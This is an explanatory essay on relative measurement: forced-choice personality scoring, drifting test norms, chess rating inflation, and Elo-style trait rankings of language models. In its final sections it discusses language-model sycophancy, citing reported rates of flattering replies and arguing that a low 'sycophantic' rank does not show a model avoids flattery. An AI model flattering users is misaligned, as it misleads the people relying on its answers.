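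Whether traits correlate positively depends on the test. The Big Five are the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality. *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* (Frick, Brown and Wetzel, 2023) takes the correlations between them from a meta-analysis. With neuroticism reversed into emotional stability, so that a high score is desirable on every trait, the average correlation was 0.31. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the realistic one for a Big Five test. Correlations among the 30 traits of the Occupational Personality Questionnaire range from −0.41 to 0.50, which is more favorable to the defenders' case. Even on that test, two people with the same gaps between their traits get the same scores, whatever their levels.

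### Thurstonian item response theory

In 2011, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares criticized the classical points system for treating a relative rank as an absolute amount. They replaced it with a model of how people choose, based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. It is an item response theory model, which means it relates a person's trait levels to the probability of each answer.

The method starts by splitting each ranking into pairs. Someone who ranks four statements in the order A, D, B, C has made six choices, such as A over B and D over C.

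Next, the model gives every statement a utility, meaning how strongly it appeals to this person at the moment of choosing. For a statement i that measures trait a,

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢηₐ + εᵢ

Here μᵢ is the statement's average appeal, ηₐ is the person's level of the trait, and εᵢ is random variation with variance ψᵢ². The loading λᵢ is how fast the appeal rises with the trait. If the trait is conscientiousness, λᵢ is positive for "I keep my paperwork in order" (a positively keyed statement) and negative for "I struggle to organize my paperwork" (a negatively keyed one).

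The person prefers statement i to statement k if tᵢ − tₖ is above zero. If k measures trait b, the probability is

P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢηₐ − λₖηᵦ) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Finally, a computer uses everyone's choices together to estimate the loadings, the differences in average appeal and the correlations between traits. It then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's choices, taking into account how common each combination of levels is in the population. This pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

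The model's ability to separate Ana from Ben depends on the loadings. Assume that each trait has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 among respondents. Ana is then 2.0 standard deviations above the mean for conscientiousness and 1.5 above it for sociability, while Ben is 1.0 and 1.5 below. Both compare a statement about being careful with one about working with other people. The statements have the same average appeal, and ψ² is 1 − λ² for each.

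| Loading of the careful statement | Loading of the other statement | Chance that Ana picks the careful one | Chance that Ben does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 81% | 57% |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | over 99% | 1% |

With equal loadings, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits, and the new model does no better than the old points. With unequal loadings, the choice also depends slightly on the overall level of the traits. (Ana and Ben are three standard deviations apart on both traits, and few pairs of people differ that much.) With loadings of opposite sign, the minus in the formula becomes a plus, and the choice depends on the sum of the traits. For example, the careful statement might be paired with "I would rather work alone". Ana is careful and sociable, so she almost always picks the careful statement, while Ben is neither and almost always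 picks working alone.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) applies this kind of scoring to language models' forced choices to avoid ipsative scores.

### When the model recovers a person's level

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares first tested their model by simulating 1,000 people with known trait levels answering tests of just two traits. When all the statements were positively keyed, estimated and true levels correlated at about 0.6 if the two traits were unrelated, and at only about 0.35 if the traits correlated at 0.5. Combining positively and negatively keyed statements raised the correlation between estimated and true levels to about 0.87 with 12 pairs and 0.92 with 24, however strongly the traits were correlated. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attributed the poor results to the forced-choice format, not to their model.

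Five traits gave better results. With 60 statements in blocks of three, the correlation was 0.86 when all statements were positively keyed and 0.93 when the keys were mixed. But the correlations among these five traits averaged zero. Reversing one trait, for example by measuring emotional stability instead of neuroticism, would have made the average positive and the recovery significantly worse.

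Bürkner and colleagues examined this weakness in 180 conditions with three to five traits and 2,000 simulated people, and in a few single runs with 30 traits and 1,000 simulated people. All blocks had three statements. The table shows the reliability of the estimates when each pair of traits correlated at 0.3 and the loadings were high (0.65 to 0.95 in absolute value).

| Simulated test | All statements positively keyed | Half negatively keyed |
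|---|---|---|
| 3 traits, 9 blocks for each | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5 traits, 27 blocks for each | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 30 traits, 9 blocks for each | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The correlations between the estimated traits were too low. In the smallest test they were off by 0.70 on average, so a true correlation of 0.3 came out at about −0.4. Classical scoring would have forced it to −0.5. With 30 traits, the same true correlation came out near zero, as expected if the estimates left out each person's general level. When Bürkner and colleagues instead used the correlations from the Occupational Personality Questionnaire, the 30-trait test did well with positively keyed statements alone, at 0.91. They considered it unrealistic for 30 traits to all correlate positively, and concluded that tests with very many traits could work without negatively keyed statements.

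A year later, the same three researchers (Schulte and colleagues) were less optimistic after running 384 conditions with 5 to 30 traits. Half the conditions used loadings modelled on a real questionnaire, with an average loading of 0.5, and reliability in that half stayed below 0.80. Among these realistic conditions, the best one with positively keyed statements had 30 traits and 1,000 people, and its typical error was 0.46 standard deviations. With an error that large, a 95% interval around an average person's score would cover 63% of the population, which is too wide to be much use for choosing between two applicants.

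Schulte and colleagues also checked whether the estimates recovered each person's average across all traits. Classical scores can't do this with positively keyed statements, because they give everyone the same average. The Thurstonian estimates did better, but their correlation with the true averages never exceeded 0.85, even with high loadings and 30 traits. When the traits were unrelated, the correlation was low and did not improve as traits were added. The researchers concluded that information about a person's level came mostly from the correlations between traits and much less from differences in loadings.

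When tests mixed positively and negatively keyed statements, both methods recovered people's averages well. Classical scoring can also use negatively keyed statements. If someone prefers "I am careful over detail" to "I would rather work alone", they get one point for conscientiousness and one for sociability. If they choose the other way, they get neither, so people's totals can differ. Recovering the averages therefore depends largely on the choice of statements, and the newer model adds a moderate gain in precision.

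These simulations had to estimate the loadings as well as people's traits, and errors in one could have caused errors in the other. Frick and colleagues avoided this by giving the model the true loadings and trait correlations. They simulated 162 designs 1,000 times each. Keying still mattered more than anything else they varied, accounting for 43% to 47% of the variation in accuracy, so poorly estimated loadings can't be the whole explanation. The average error was 0.28 standard deviations when half or two-thirds of the comparisons were between oppositely keyed statements, and 0.39 when all statements were positively keyed. It rose to 0.47 when all statements were positively keyed and the traits were positively correlated.

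### Why not always mix the keys?

Negatively keyed statements allow the faking that forced choice was meant to prevent. An applicant choosing between "I am careful over detail" and "I struggle to organize my paperwork" can see which answer the employer wants. Bürkner and colleagues argue that statements in a block can't be both equally desirable and oppositely keyed. If nearly every applicant picks the same statement, the block also yields much less information than it does in the simulations, where everyone answers honestly.

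Frick and colleagues cite two studies in which groups of people faked less on forced-choice tests with mixed keys than on rating scales. So mixing the keys may weaken the protection against faking without removing it. The size of that loss matters a great deal to an employer, and a few applicants can fake very successfully even when average faking in the group is low.

Better design might reduce the need for negative statements. Bürkner's later paper, *On the information obtainable from comparative judgments*, derives optimal designs and upper limits on accuracy, and concludes that a forced-choice test can reduce faking and still be accurate enough for decisions about individuals. *On bank assembly and block selection in multidimensional forced-choice adaptive assessments* simulates tests that choose each block based on the person's earlier answers. These tests generally estimated traits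 very well using only positively keyed statements, including when the traits were positively correlated, but one rule for choosing blocks did badly when the test was assembled as the person answered.

Results from real people are harder to interpret, because nobody knows their true trait levels. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had 438 British volunteers rate and then rank the same 60 statements, which had mixed keys. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.82 for extraversion. In another questionnaire, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares analysed later, changing the scoring made less difference than changing the format. Bürkner and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.88 between Thurstonian and classical scores from the same choices, compared with 0.70 between Thurstonian scores and ratings. One study that Schulte and colleagues cite found that classical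 scores predicted job performance, with an average correlation of 0.38, but Thurstonian scores from the same questionnaire did not.

### A zero point set by the respondents

Even when the model works perfectly, its scores have no natural zero. Suppose that everyone's level of a trait rises by c, and that the average appeal of each statement about it falls by λ times c. The utilities don't change:

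(μ − λc) + λ(η + c) = μ + λη

In Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's model, adding a constant to everyone's level of a trait and adjusting the intercepts to compensate doesn't change the probability of any choice. Neither does doubling all the trait levels and halving the loadings. Researchers therefore can't determine a trait's average or variance from the choices alone, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set the average to 0 and the variance to 1 across the respondents. A conscientiousness score of 1.0 means one standard deviation above the average of the people whose answers the researchers used to fit the model.

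This is how the method removes the dependence on rival traits. Ana can score high on every trait and Ben low on every trait, but only relative to other respondents. For example, Dana might score 1.0 on conscientiousness among this year's applicants to a company. Next year's applicants are half a standard deviation more conscientious on average and equally varied. If Dana applies again, unchanged, and the company refits the model to the new group, her score falls to 0.5. If all the applicants, including Dana, became more conscientious by the same amount, nobody's score would change.

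The company could keep this year's loadings and thresholds, as many testing programmes do. Dana's score would then stay at 1.0, but it would still mean one standard deviation above this year's applicants. Her other scores also depend on that group. If its conscientious applicants tend to be calm, the model's estimate of Dana's calmness will rise because she is conscientious, especially if her own choices leave her calmness uncertain.

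How one person's scores on two traits compare also depends on the group. In a very sociable group, someone who usually picks sociable statements over conscientious ones could still score higher for conscientiousness than for sociability, because the others pick sociable statements even more often. A classical score would at least show which kind of statement the person preferred.

All of this can also apply to ratings. Item response models for ratings usually fix the average and variance in the same way, and Cattell's 1944 definition of normative measurement involved standard scores based on a population. But ratings also show how many statements a person agreed with, such as eleven out of twelve about being careful, which a reader can interpret without knowing how anyone else answered, whereas forced choices record only which statements the person chose over others. If the respondents are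 language models, the zero point comes from the models, or the personas they adopt, that the researchers happened to test.

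## Human tests and ratings scored against other people

A score measured against a group's average is easy to interpret as long as the group stays the same. Schools, test publishers and chess federations have kept such scores for decades while the groups changed, and their records show the problems this causes.

The educational psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished norm-referenced from criterion-referenced measurement in a 1963 article. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a look back at the idea, recounts that Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods meant mainly for comparing them with one another. A ranking can identify the best trainee in a class without showing whether any of the trainees can do the job.

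By 1963 Glaser was worried that norm-referenced tests could miss successful teaching. Their designers want questions that spread people out, so they tend to drop a question that everyone answers correctly, even if it covers what the course set out to teach. Findeis and colleagues' definition of a trait similarly leaves out whatever all models have in common. According to Frederiksen and White, in *Intelligent Tutors Intelligent Testers*, norm-referenced tests mainly served to select students for a programme or to assess its outcomes. Glaser wanted tests that would show a teacher which skills each pupil already had, so that teaching could start from there.

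### IQ tests with old norms

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a sample of people, the norm group, and usually sets their average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Anyone who takes the test later gets a score relative to that group, which may have taken the test twenty years earlier.

James Flynn used the dates of test norms to measure change between generations. He collected studies in which the same people had taken two IQ tests with norm groups from different years. Suppose a class averages 100 on a test with new norms and 106 on a test with norms from twenty years earlier. The class's ability hasn't changed, so the older norm group must have been weaker by six points. From 73 studies covering 7,500 people aged 2 to 48, Flynn calculated that white Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* quotes the figure from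 his 1984 paper as 13.8 points, or 0.3 points a year. Someone of average ability in 1978 would have scored about 114 on the 1932 norms, ahead of 82% of that norm group.

Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new set of norms, so the rise barely showed in the averages. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, credit researchers in 1968 with being the first to interpret changes in IQ scores as differences between generations. Flynn first described the rise systematically in papers from the 1980s, about eighty years after the first IQ tests.

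Old norms can seriously distort classifications that depend on a cut-off. Clinicians have often treated an IQ below 70 as a sign of intellectual disability. With fresh norms, about 2.3% of people score below 70. With 25-year-old norms, everyone scores about 7.5 points higher, so only 0.6% fall below 70. Graham (2001), citing Flynn, writes that old norms cut the number of children with this classification from 8.8 million in 1947 to 2.6 million in 1972. These figures look doubtful, because 8.8 million would have been nearly a fifth of all American children, but their ratio is close to what 25 years of drift would produce.

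Flynn's method shows that later generations did better on the same questions. It doesn't explain why, or show that they were more intelligent in general. Over the last two decades of the same period, American high-school students' average score on the SAT, the college admission test, fell.

### Every state above average

According to Phelps in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, was surprised that the state's pupils kept scoring above the national average even though the state did poorly on other measures of schooling. He surveyed the other states, and Education Week (1987) reported that he got average scores from the 32 states that tested elementary pupils statewide and averages from selected districts in the remaining 18. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) reported that every one of the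 fifty states scored above the national average. A second survey found 48 states above the national average.

The "national average" was the average of a norm group tested some years before, so every state could score above it. The dispute was over how the states had done so. Test publishers said that pupils had improved since the norms were set, Education Week (1988) reported. Cannell disagreed because other indicators of achievement showed no such gains, and he suspected that educators were manipulating the tests. In *"Lake Woebegone," Twenty Years Later*, Cannell (2006) described the whole testing system as corrupt.

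Later researchers cited the same figures as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps (2005) went back to Cannell's data and found no support for this. If anything, scores were more inflated where the stakes were low and in states with a history of poor results. Because there are only fifty states and they differ in many ways, this is better evidence against the simple claim that high stakes inflate scores than for any other explanation.

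A test score measured against old norms goes up if pupils learn more, teachers rehearse the questions with them, or someone changes wrong answers on the answer sheets. Telling these causes apart requires a second test that nobody has had a reason to prepare for.

### Resetting the SAT

The SAT's makers have used both a changing reference group and a fixed one. Between 1926 and 1941 they readjusted the scores to average 500, on a scale from 200 to 800. After 1941 they used a section of each exam to link it to earlier editions (a procedure called test equating), so a score of 500 still represented the average of the 1941 group.

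That group was elite, and by 1990 the students taking the test were far more numerous and more diverse (Diegmueller, 1994, *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century*). Their averages were below 500, especially on the verbal section. In April 1995 the College Board, which owns the test, "recentred" both sections so that the 1990 group averaged about 500. The 1990 group had taken 35 editions of the test between October 1988 and June 1990 (Dorans, 2002, *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*).

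The blog post *SAT equivalent scores* (2011) lists a new score of 700 as equivalent to an old 640 in verbal and an old 710 in mathematics. A student with those old scores therefore looked 70 points better at mathematics on the old scale and equally good at both on the new one. The student was further above the 1941 group in mathematics than in verbal on the old scale, but the two results were about equally unusual among the students of 1990.

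The education historian Diane Ravitch objected that setting both averages to 500 hid a real weakness, because verbal scores had repeatedly lagged behind mathematics. The College Board's president, Donald Stewart, who wanted scores that compared today's students with each other, replied in Education Week (1996) that "we reflect today's college-going population, not the population of 1941". With a conversion table, a reader can still make that comparison and also see the verbal lag. If the College Board had kept resetting both averages to 500 without linking the editions, as it did before 1941, the averages would not have shown the lag at all.

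### Frozen norms and moving norms

These cases involve two different failures. Suppose that one person and the average person both start with a test score of 100. Over the next twenty years, everyone else's performance improves by 0.3 points a year, while that one person's stays the same.

| Twenty years later | Score on the original norms | Score on current norms |
|---|---|---|
| The person who hasn't changed | 100 | 94 |
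| The average person | 106 | 100 |

Frozen norms record the improvement, but they gradually stop describing anyone's position among living people. A parent who reads 106 as "above average" is therefore wrong, and so is a state that reads its test results that way. Moving norms keep each person's position up to date but hide whatever everyone has in common. Readers would be wrong to conclude from the steady 100 that there was no progress in twenty years, or to read the drop to 94 as a decline.

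Re-norming replaces an out-of-date comparison group with a current one, but new scores then can't be compared with old ones unless someone gives both versions of the test to the same people, as researchers did in the studies Flynn collected.

### Norms inside people's heads

When people rate how hard-working they are from 1 to 7, they have to decide what counts as hard work, and they may use the people around them as the norm. Suppose everyone answers 4 if they work the average hours for their town, and adds or subtracts one point for every five hours above or below that average. A town that averages 40 hours a week and a town that averages 50 will both have an average rating of 4. Someone who works 45 hours will answer 5 in the first town and 3 in the second.

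Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, called this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning they put more weight on the group, but self-ratings from the two regions didn't show this. When the researchers manipulated which group people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. They also report that people from different cultural backgrounds differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries. That would be strange if self-ratings measured culture directly, but it makes sense if people in the same country rate themselves against a shared standard.

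The evidence depends on the experts being right, because the self-ratings look wrong only in light of the experts' agreement. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls the effect widely discussed but under-examined and tests its premise with two large international surveys. Researchers can also check people's standards by having them all rate the same described individuals, a method known as anchoring vignettes. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* applies this method to conscientiousness.

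The effect is harder to correct than an old norm table because a researcher reading a 5 on a questionnaire doesn't know whom the respondent had in mind as a comparison, whereas a test publisher knows who was in its norm group.

### How chess ratings drift

Chess ratings have no norm group from a particular year. They compare players with whoever else is playing, and that pool changes every month. After each game,

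new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

The score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected score comes from the Elo formula, and K controls how far one game can move a rating. If both players have the same K, one gains what the other loses, so the total number of points stays the same.

Suppose a junior with an accurate rating of 1200 joins a club of 30 players, then improves and reaches 1500. The 300 points come from the other members, who lose 10 each on average even though they play as well as before. Ratings have deflated, meaning the same number now stands for better play. If the junior then leaves, the other members do not get the 300 points back.

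Ratings can also inflate. If a newcomer starts at 1500 but plays at a 1200 level, loses 300 points to the other club members and then quits, those members end up rated 10 points higher without playing any better. If every member improves by the same amount, the ratings stay the same, but each rating now represents stronger play.

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, partly counters deflation by giving new juniors a K of 40. A junior who beats an adult with a K of 20 gains twice what the adult loses, which adds points to the pool. Sonas (2024) points out in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* that this doesn't help when two improving juniors play each other.

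Jeff Sonas, a longtime consultant to FIDE, found that its chess ratings exaggerated the differences between players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%, but over five years of games such players scored only 68%. A player with a K-factor of 20 could therefore expect to lose around 16 rating points over ten games against opponents rated 200 points lower. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, the differences in results were about 60% as large as the differences in ratings.

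Sonas mainly blames the formula for a newcomer's first rating, which made low ratings too low and high ratings too high. This did little harm from 2010 to 2013, because newcomers who started too low took points from established players while those who started too high gave points back. But FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1000 in 2012, and getting a rating became easier from 2015. Starting ratings between 1000 and 1199 became the most common. These ratings also rose fastest once the players met established opponents, so far more newcomers were now taking points than giving them.

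The new rules took effect on 1 March 2024. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists four changes:

- Players with ratings between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase. The formula in FIDE's proposal was 0.40 × (2000 − rating), which moves 1000 to 1400 and 1500 to 1700.
- The minimum rating rose to 1400.
- A newcomer's first rating now includes two imaginary draws against opponents with ratings of 1800, which pulls extreme results towards the middle.
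- A rating gap of more than 400 points began to count as 400 in every game. For the previous two years, a player could benefit from this only once per tournament. (In October 2025 FIDE ended the allowance for players with ratings of 2650 or more, according to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*.)

When Sonas simulated the one-time increase on games from 2022 and 2023, it removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. Critics doubted that the effect would last. *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players* quotes Otto Milvang, who argued that the plan still had no mechanism to prevent deflation. He also said that nobody could tell whether the large difference between Indian and German players' ratings was real. Games can settle this only if enough Indians and Germans play each other.

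*FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reports that the average rating was still falling in June 2025, with about 3,500 new players a month and many players clustered at the 1400 minimum. A falling average is weak evidence of deflation, because new beginners lower it even if every rating is accurate.

The fact that favourites score less than their ratings predict is better evidence, but only about how far the gaps between ratings are stretched. If every rating fell by the same amount, the expected scores would not change, so detecting such a fall requires evidence other than game results.

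### Checking ratings against the moves

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) analyzed the moves in more than 6,000 tournament games from three periods, each between two players with almost the same rating, such as 2500. The chess program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

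They then modelled how a player chooses. If a move is worse than the best one by δ (with errors counting for less when one side is already well ahead), it gets the weight

y = exp(−(δ/s)ᶜ)

The player chooses the best move, which has a weight of 1, with probability p₀. The player chooses any other move with probability p₀ to the power 1/y, where y is that move's weight, so worse moves are less likely. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The parameter s describes how well the player notices small differences between moves, with lower values meaning more skill, and c describes how consistently the player avoids bad ones. Both come from fitting the model to the moves that players at each rating made.

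If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in 2009 would have made worse moves than players rated 2500 in 1976. The table shows how often players chose the move the program ranked first.

| Players' rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 2500 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| 2400 | 51.7% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| 2300 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and perhaps some deflation. Their check is fairly coarse. In the latest period, 100 rating points correspond to only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points of agreement with the program, so the rise from 53.0% to 54.2% at 2600 could mean deflation of nearly 100 points. But the average error at 2600 got slightly worse over the same years, which suggests inflation. They had not yet calculated margins of error. Their results make large inflation unlikely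 but don't rule out a drift of a few dozen points.

That was enough to show whether higher ratings meant better play, which ratings alone could not show. In the 1970s, only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov were rated above 2700, while in the 2000s thirty or more players usually were. Without inflation, the newer players must have been better than nearly all the stars of the 1970s.

Regan later applied the same approach to Sonas's proposal. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), agreement with the computer rose in a straight line with rating above 2000, but the line bent below that. Raising the low ratings roughly as Sonas suggested straightened the line, although one version of the measure supported moving 1000 to about 1335 instead of 1400. This is useful support for the proposal because it doesn't depend on the game results Sonas used.

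Regan also found players whose ratings had fallen far behind their strength during the pandemic, when there were few official games. Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player, was rated 1845 when Regan's formula put her at 2398, or 2224 in a version that allows for slower average improvement among teenage girls. Whatever the result, each master who faced her ended up with about 5 fewer rating points than if her own rating had been fair. Regan proposed resetting the whole rating system based on the quality of players' moves. One reader objected that human strength should be measured only by play between humans. Regan's scale is also tied to a particular period, since he calibrated it on games from 2010 to 2019.

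*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) used the share of draws to detect a change shared across players, without examining any moves. It analysed 3.9 million chess games from March 2015 to November 2023. In September 2020, a much stronger version of the free chess program Stockfish came out, which anyone could use to prepare. The median rating barely changed afterwards, going from 1951 to 1928, but the share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%. Strong players draw more often than weak ones. Judging by draws, a rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponded to 2144 before it, and 1700 to 1906.

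The rise in draws was about four percentage points even when the same two players met again with the same colours, so it didn't come mainly from a change in who was playing. Ratings didn't reflect it because a draw counts as half a win, so average scores stay the same if draws replace wins and losses equally. In Go, where draws are very rare, a shared improvement might not show up in the results at all, and researchers had to judge the quality of moves instead.

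Ben-Moshe and Genesove think better preparation is the likely cause, though they had no data on who used the program and can't rule out that players became more cautious. Deflation of the kind Sonas describes, in which players lose points without getting worse, would also make a 2000-rated player stronger than before. Under Ben-Moshe and Genesove's explanation, players improved but their ratings didn't rise. The results alone can't distinguish these explanations, but checking the moves might.

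### When relative position is what matters

The failure of moving norms to show a change shared by everyone may not matter at all for selection. A university with 500 places and 2,000 applicants needs to know which applicants are strongest, not whether all of them are better prepared than their parents were. Chess organizers mostly use ratings to pair players and to decide who qualifies for an event. These uses depend only on the differences between ratings, so a drift that affects everyone equally does no harm.

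Stated standards also draw on norms. Whoever decides how well a ten-year-old should read will probably start from how well ten-year-olds usually read. If reading improves, the standard can become outdated, just as a norm table can, but its meaning stays clear because the tasks are written down.

Selection requires every candidate's score to refer to the same group. An admissions officer in 1996 who compared an old verbal score of 640 with a new one of 690 should have preferred the 640, because it converts to 700 on the new scale.

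## Experiments that rank traits within one language model

A language model's description of itself may not match how it behaves, so some researchers make the model choose how to behave instead of answering a questionnaire. Maiya and colleagues needed such a measure to check their character training, which fine-tunes a model to take on a persona such as "sarcastic" or "loving". According to co-author Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, no evaluations of character training existed at the time.

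### A silent choice between two traits

In each trial, the model receives two traits drawn at random from a list of 144. It adopts one without saying which and replies to a random prompt from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Another language model, GLM 4.5 Air, then guesses which trait it adopted. With 25,000 guesses, each trait appears in about 347 comparisons. Maiya and colleagues also varied the instruction, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or either one at random.

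The scores are meant to show which traits the model prefers, but they also depend on how it writes and how the judge interprets its answers. Suppose a model has to choose between "structured" and "fierce". It chooses "fierce" but answers in numbered steps, as it usually does, and the judge names "structured". The instruction to choose at random could help measure this effect. If a model followed it, every trait should score about 1000, and any differences larger than sampling error would come from the writing or the judging.

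Maiya and colleagues tested three small models before and after training. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "colloquial", and Google's Gemma 3 4B had "anxious" as its top trait. After training on the "loving" persona, the average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 to 0.87, and each model's scores became much more spread out.

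Some convergence was to be expected, because all three models learned the same persona from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge. If the trained models expressed traits in the teacher's style, the judge may have found the traits easier to recognize, which would spread out the scores even if the models' preferences stayed the same. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend repeating the test with human raters and other judges.

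They also found that training on a persona lowered the scores of opposing traits. Training on the "loving" persona, for example, lowered the score for "arrogant", although the training statements described only desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the persona. However, some traits had to fall because the average score is fixed. If training raised 20 traits by 200 points each, the other 124 would fall by an average of 32 points, even if the training was unrelated to them. The evidence for their interpretation therefore lies in which traits fell furthest.

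### Nine models on the same list

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the method to nine models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. It used the same 144 traits and the same judge, with 10,256 trials for each model.

The nine models' trait rankings were mostly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models. The correlation was lowest for Qwen 3 and Trinity-Mini (0.636) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906). Traits such as "structured", "systematic" and "precise" ranked near the top, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for all nine models.

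Ranks varied most for traits in the middle of the list. Krishna and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each trait's nine ranks, which averaged 9.2 places for the top 20 traits and 22.5 for those ranked 51 to 100. In this middle group, "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful" varied the most. The researchers concluded that models develop distinct personalities through these middle traits.

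Krishna and colleagues also grouped 15 traits as "Assistant" (such as "methodical" and "factual") and 17 as "Creative" (such as "poetic", "humorous" and "bold"). Every model scored higher on the Assistant traits than on the Creative ones. The Creative averages of Grok 4 Fast, Qwen 3 and Ministral came closest to 1000, so the researchers called these models more creative. GPT-5.1 had the lowest Creative average, 757.

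The last comparison was between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. Their trait rankings correlated at 0.831, but some traits changed rank considerably. "Poetic" fell from 29th in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "structured" from 9th to 1st. This fits the complaints of users who found OpenAI's newer models colder and more mechanical.

### What a low rank for "sycophantic" means

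The rankings in *Same Voice, Different Lab* show that when an instruction offered "sycophantic" and another trait, the judge usually decided that the model had chosen the other one. The paper describes the models as suppressing sycophancy, which is a broader claim.

A model with that result could still flatter users often. If a model flattered users in 60% of its ordinary replies but never chose an unflattering label for itself, "sycophantic" would come last in its ranking. Another model might flatter users in only 5% of its replies but choose between labels at random, which would put "sycophantic" near the middle. The list also contains "agreeable", "deferential" and "encouraging", so a model can avoid "sycophantic" and still choose a trait that leads to flattery.

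Krishna and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% between the two generations of its models. Sycophancy could rank among the bottom 15 traits at either rate.

The rankings can't show how strongly a model expresses its traits either. Suppose one model sounds faintly warm when it chooses "warm", and another gushes. If the judge recognizes the choice in both cases, "warm" gets the same credit. Like other ipsative scores, the 144 scores also can't show whether a model is high or low on the listed traits overall.

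### How much could be noise?

The estimates below are inferences from the published figures, and Krishna and colleagues do not make them.

Each trial involves two traits, so a trait takes part in about 2 × 10,256 / 144 = 142 comparisons. For a trait that wins about half of them, the standard error is

(400 / ln 10) × 1 / √(142 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29 Elo points

A 95% margin is therefore about 57 points either way, and wider for traits near the top or bottom. There are 10,296 possible pairs of traits, so each pair was compared about once on average. That is far too few comparisons to estimate a win rate for each pair and check it against the Bradley-Terry model.

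This noise changes ranks more where scores are closer together. Suppose a model's 144 trait scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points. Near the average, there are about 38 traits per 100 points, so an error of 29 points moves a trait by about 11 places. Two standard deviations above the average, there are only about 5 traits per 100 points, so even a larger error moves a trait by only a place or two.

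"Poetic" fell too far for the change to be noise. With the same bell curve, 95 places correspond to about 290 points, roughly six times the standard error of the difference. "Mystical" fell from 111th to 136th, or about 125 points. This is weaker evidence of a real change, because a couple of the 144 traits would probably move that far by chance.

#### The disagreement in the middle

Crowding also affects the conclusion about distinct personalities. If two models' scores for a trait differ by 60 points, the trait's rank may differ between them by more than 20 places in the middle of the list but by only a few near the top. A trait in first place can't rise, and a trait that some models rank very high and others very low will have an average near the middle.

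We can estimate how much of the pattern this explains by assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the typical disagreement between models is the same number of points for every trait. We choose that number so that the average rank correlation between models is 0.763, as Krishna and colleagues found.

| Average rank of the traits | Standard deviation of ranks, as measured | Expected if models disagree equally about every trait |
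|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | 21 |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | 17 |

Assuming that the models disagree equally about every trait reproduces almost the whole pattern. The models agree somewhat more about the top 20 traits than this calculation predicts, but there is no sign of unusual disagreement about the middle traits. Models may well differ in how poetic or playful they are, but the larger differences in rank don't show that they differ more on these traits than on others.

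#### The "creative" models

Krishna and colleagues found that models with more creative profiles had a narrower spread of scores (rank correlation 0.87), and they suggest that these models have a more neutral identity. But random choices would produce the same relationship by pulling scores towards the centre, 1000. All nine models score below 1000 on Creative traits and above it on Assistant traits, so any pull towards the centre raises the Creative average and lowers the Assistant one.

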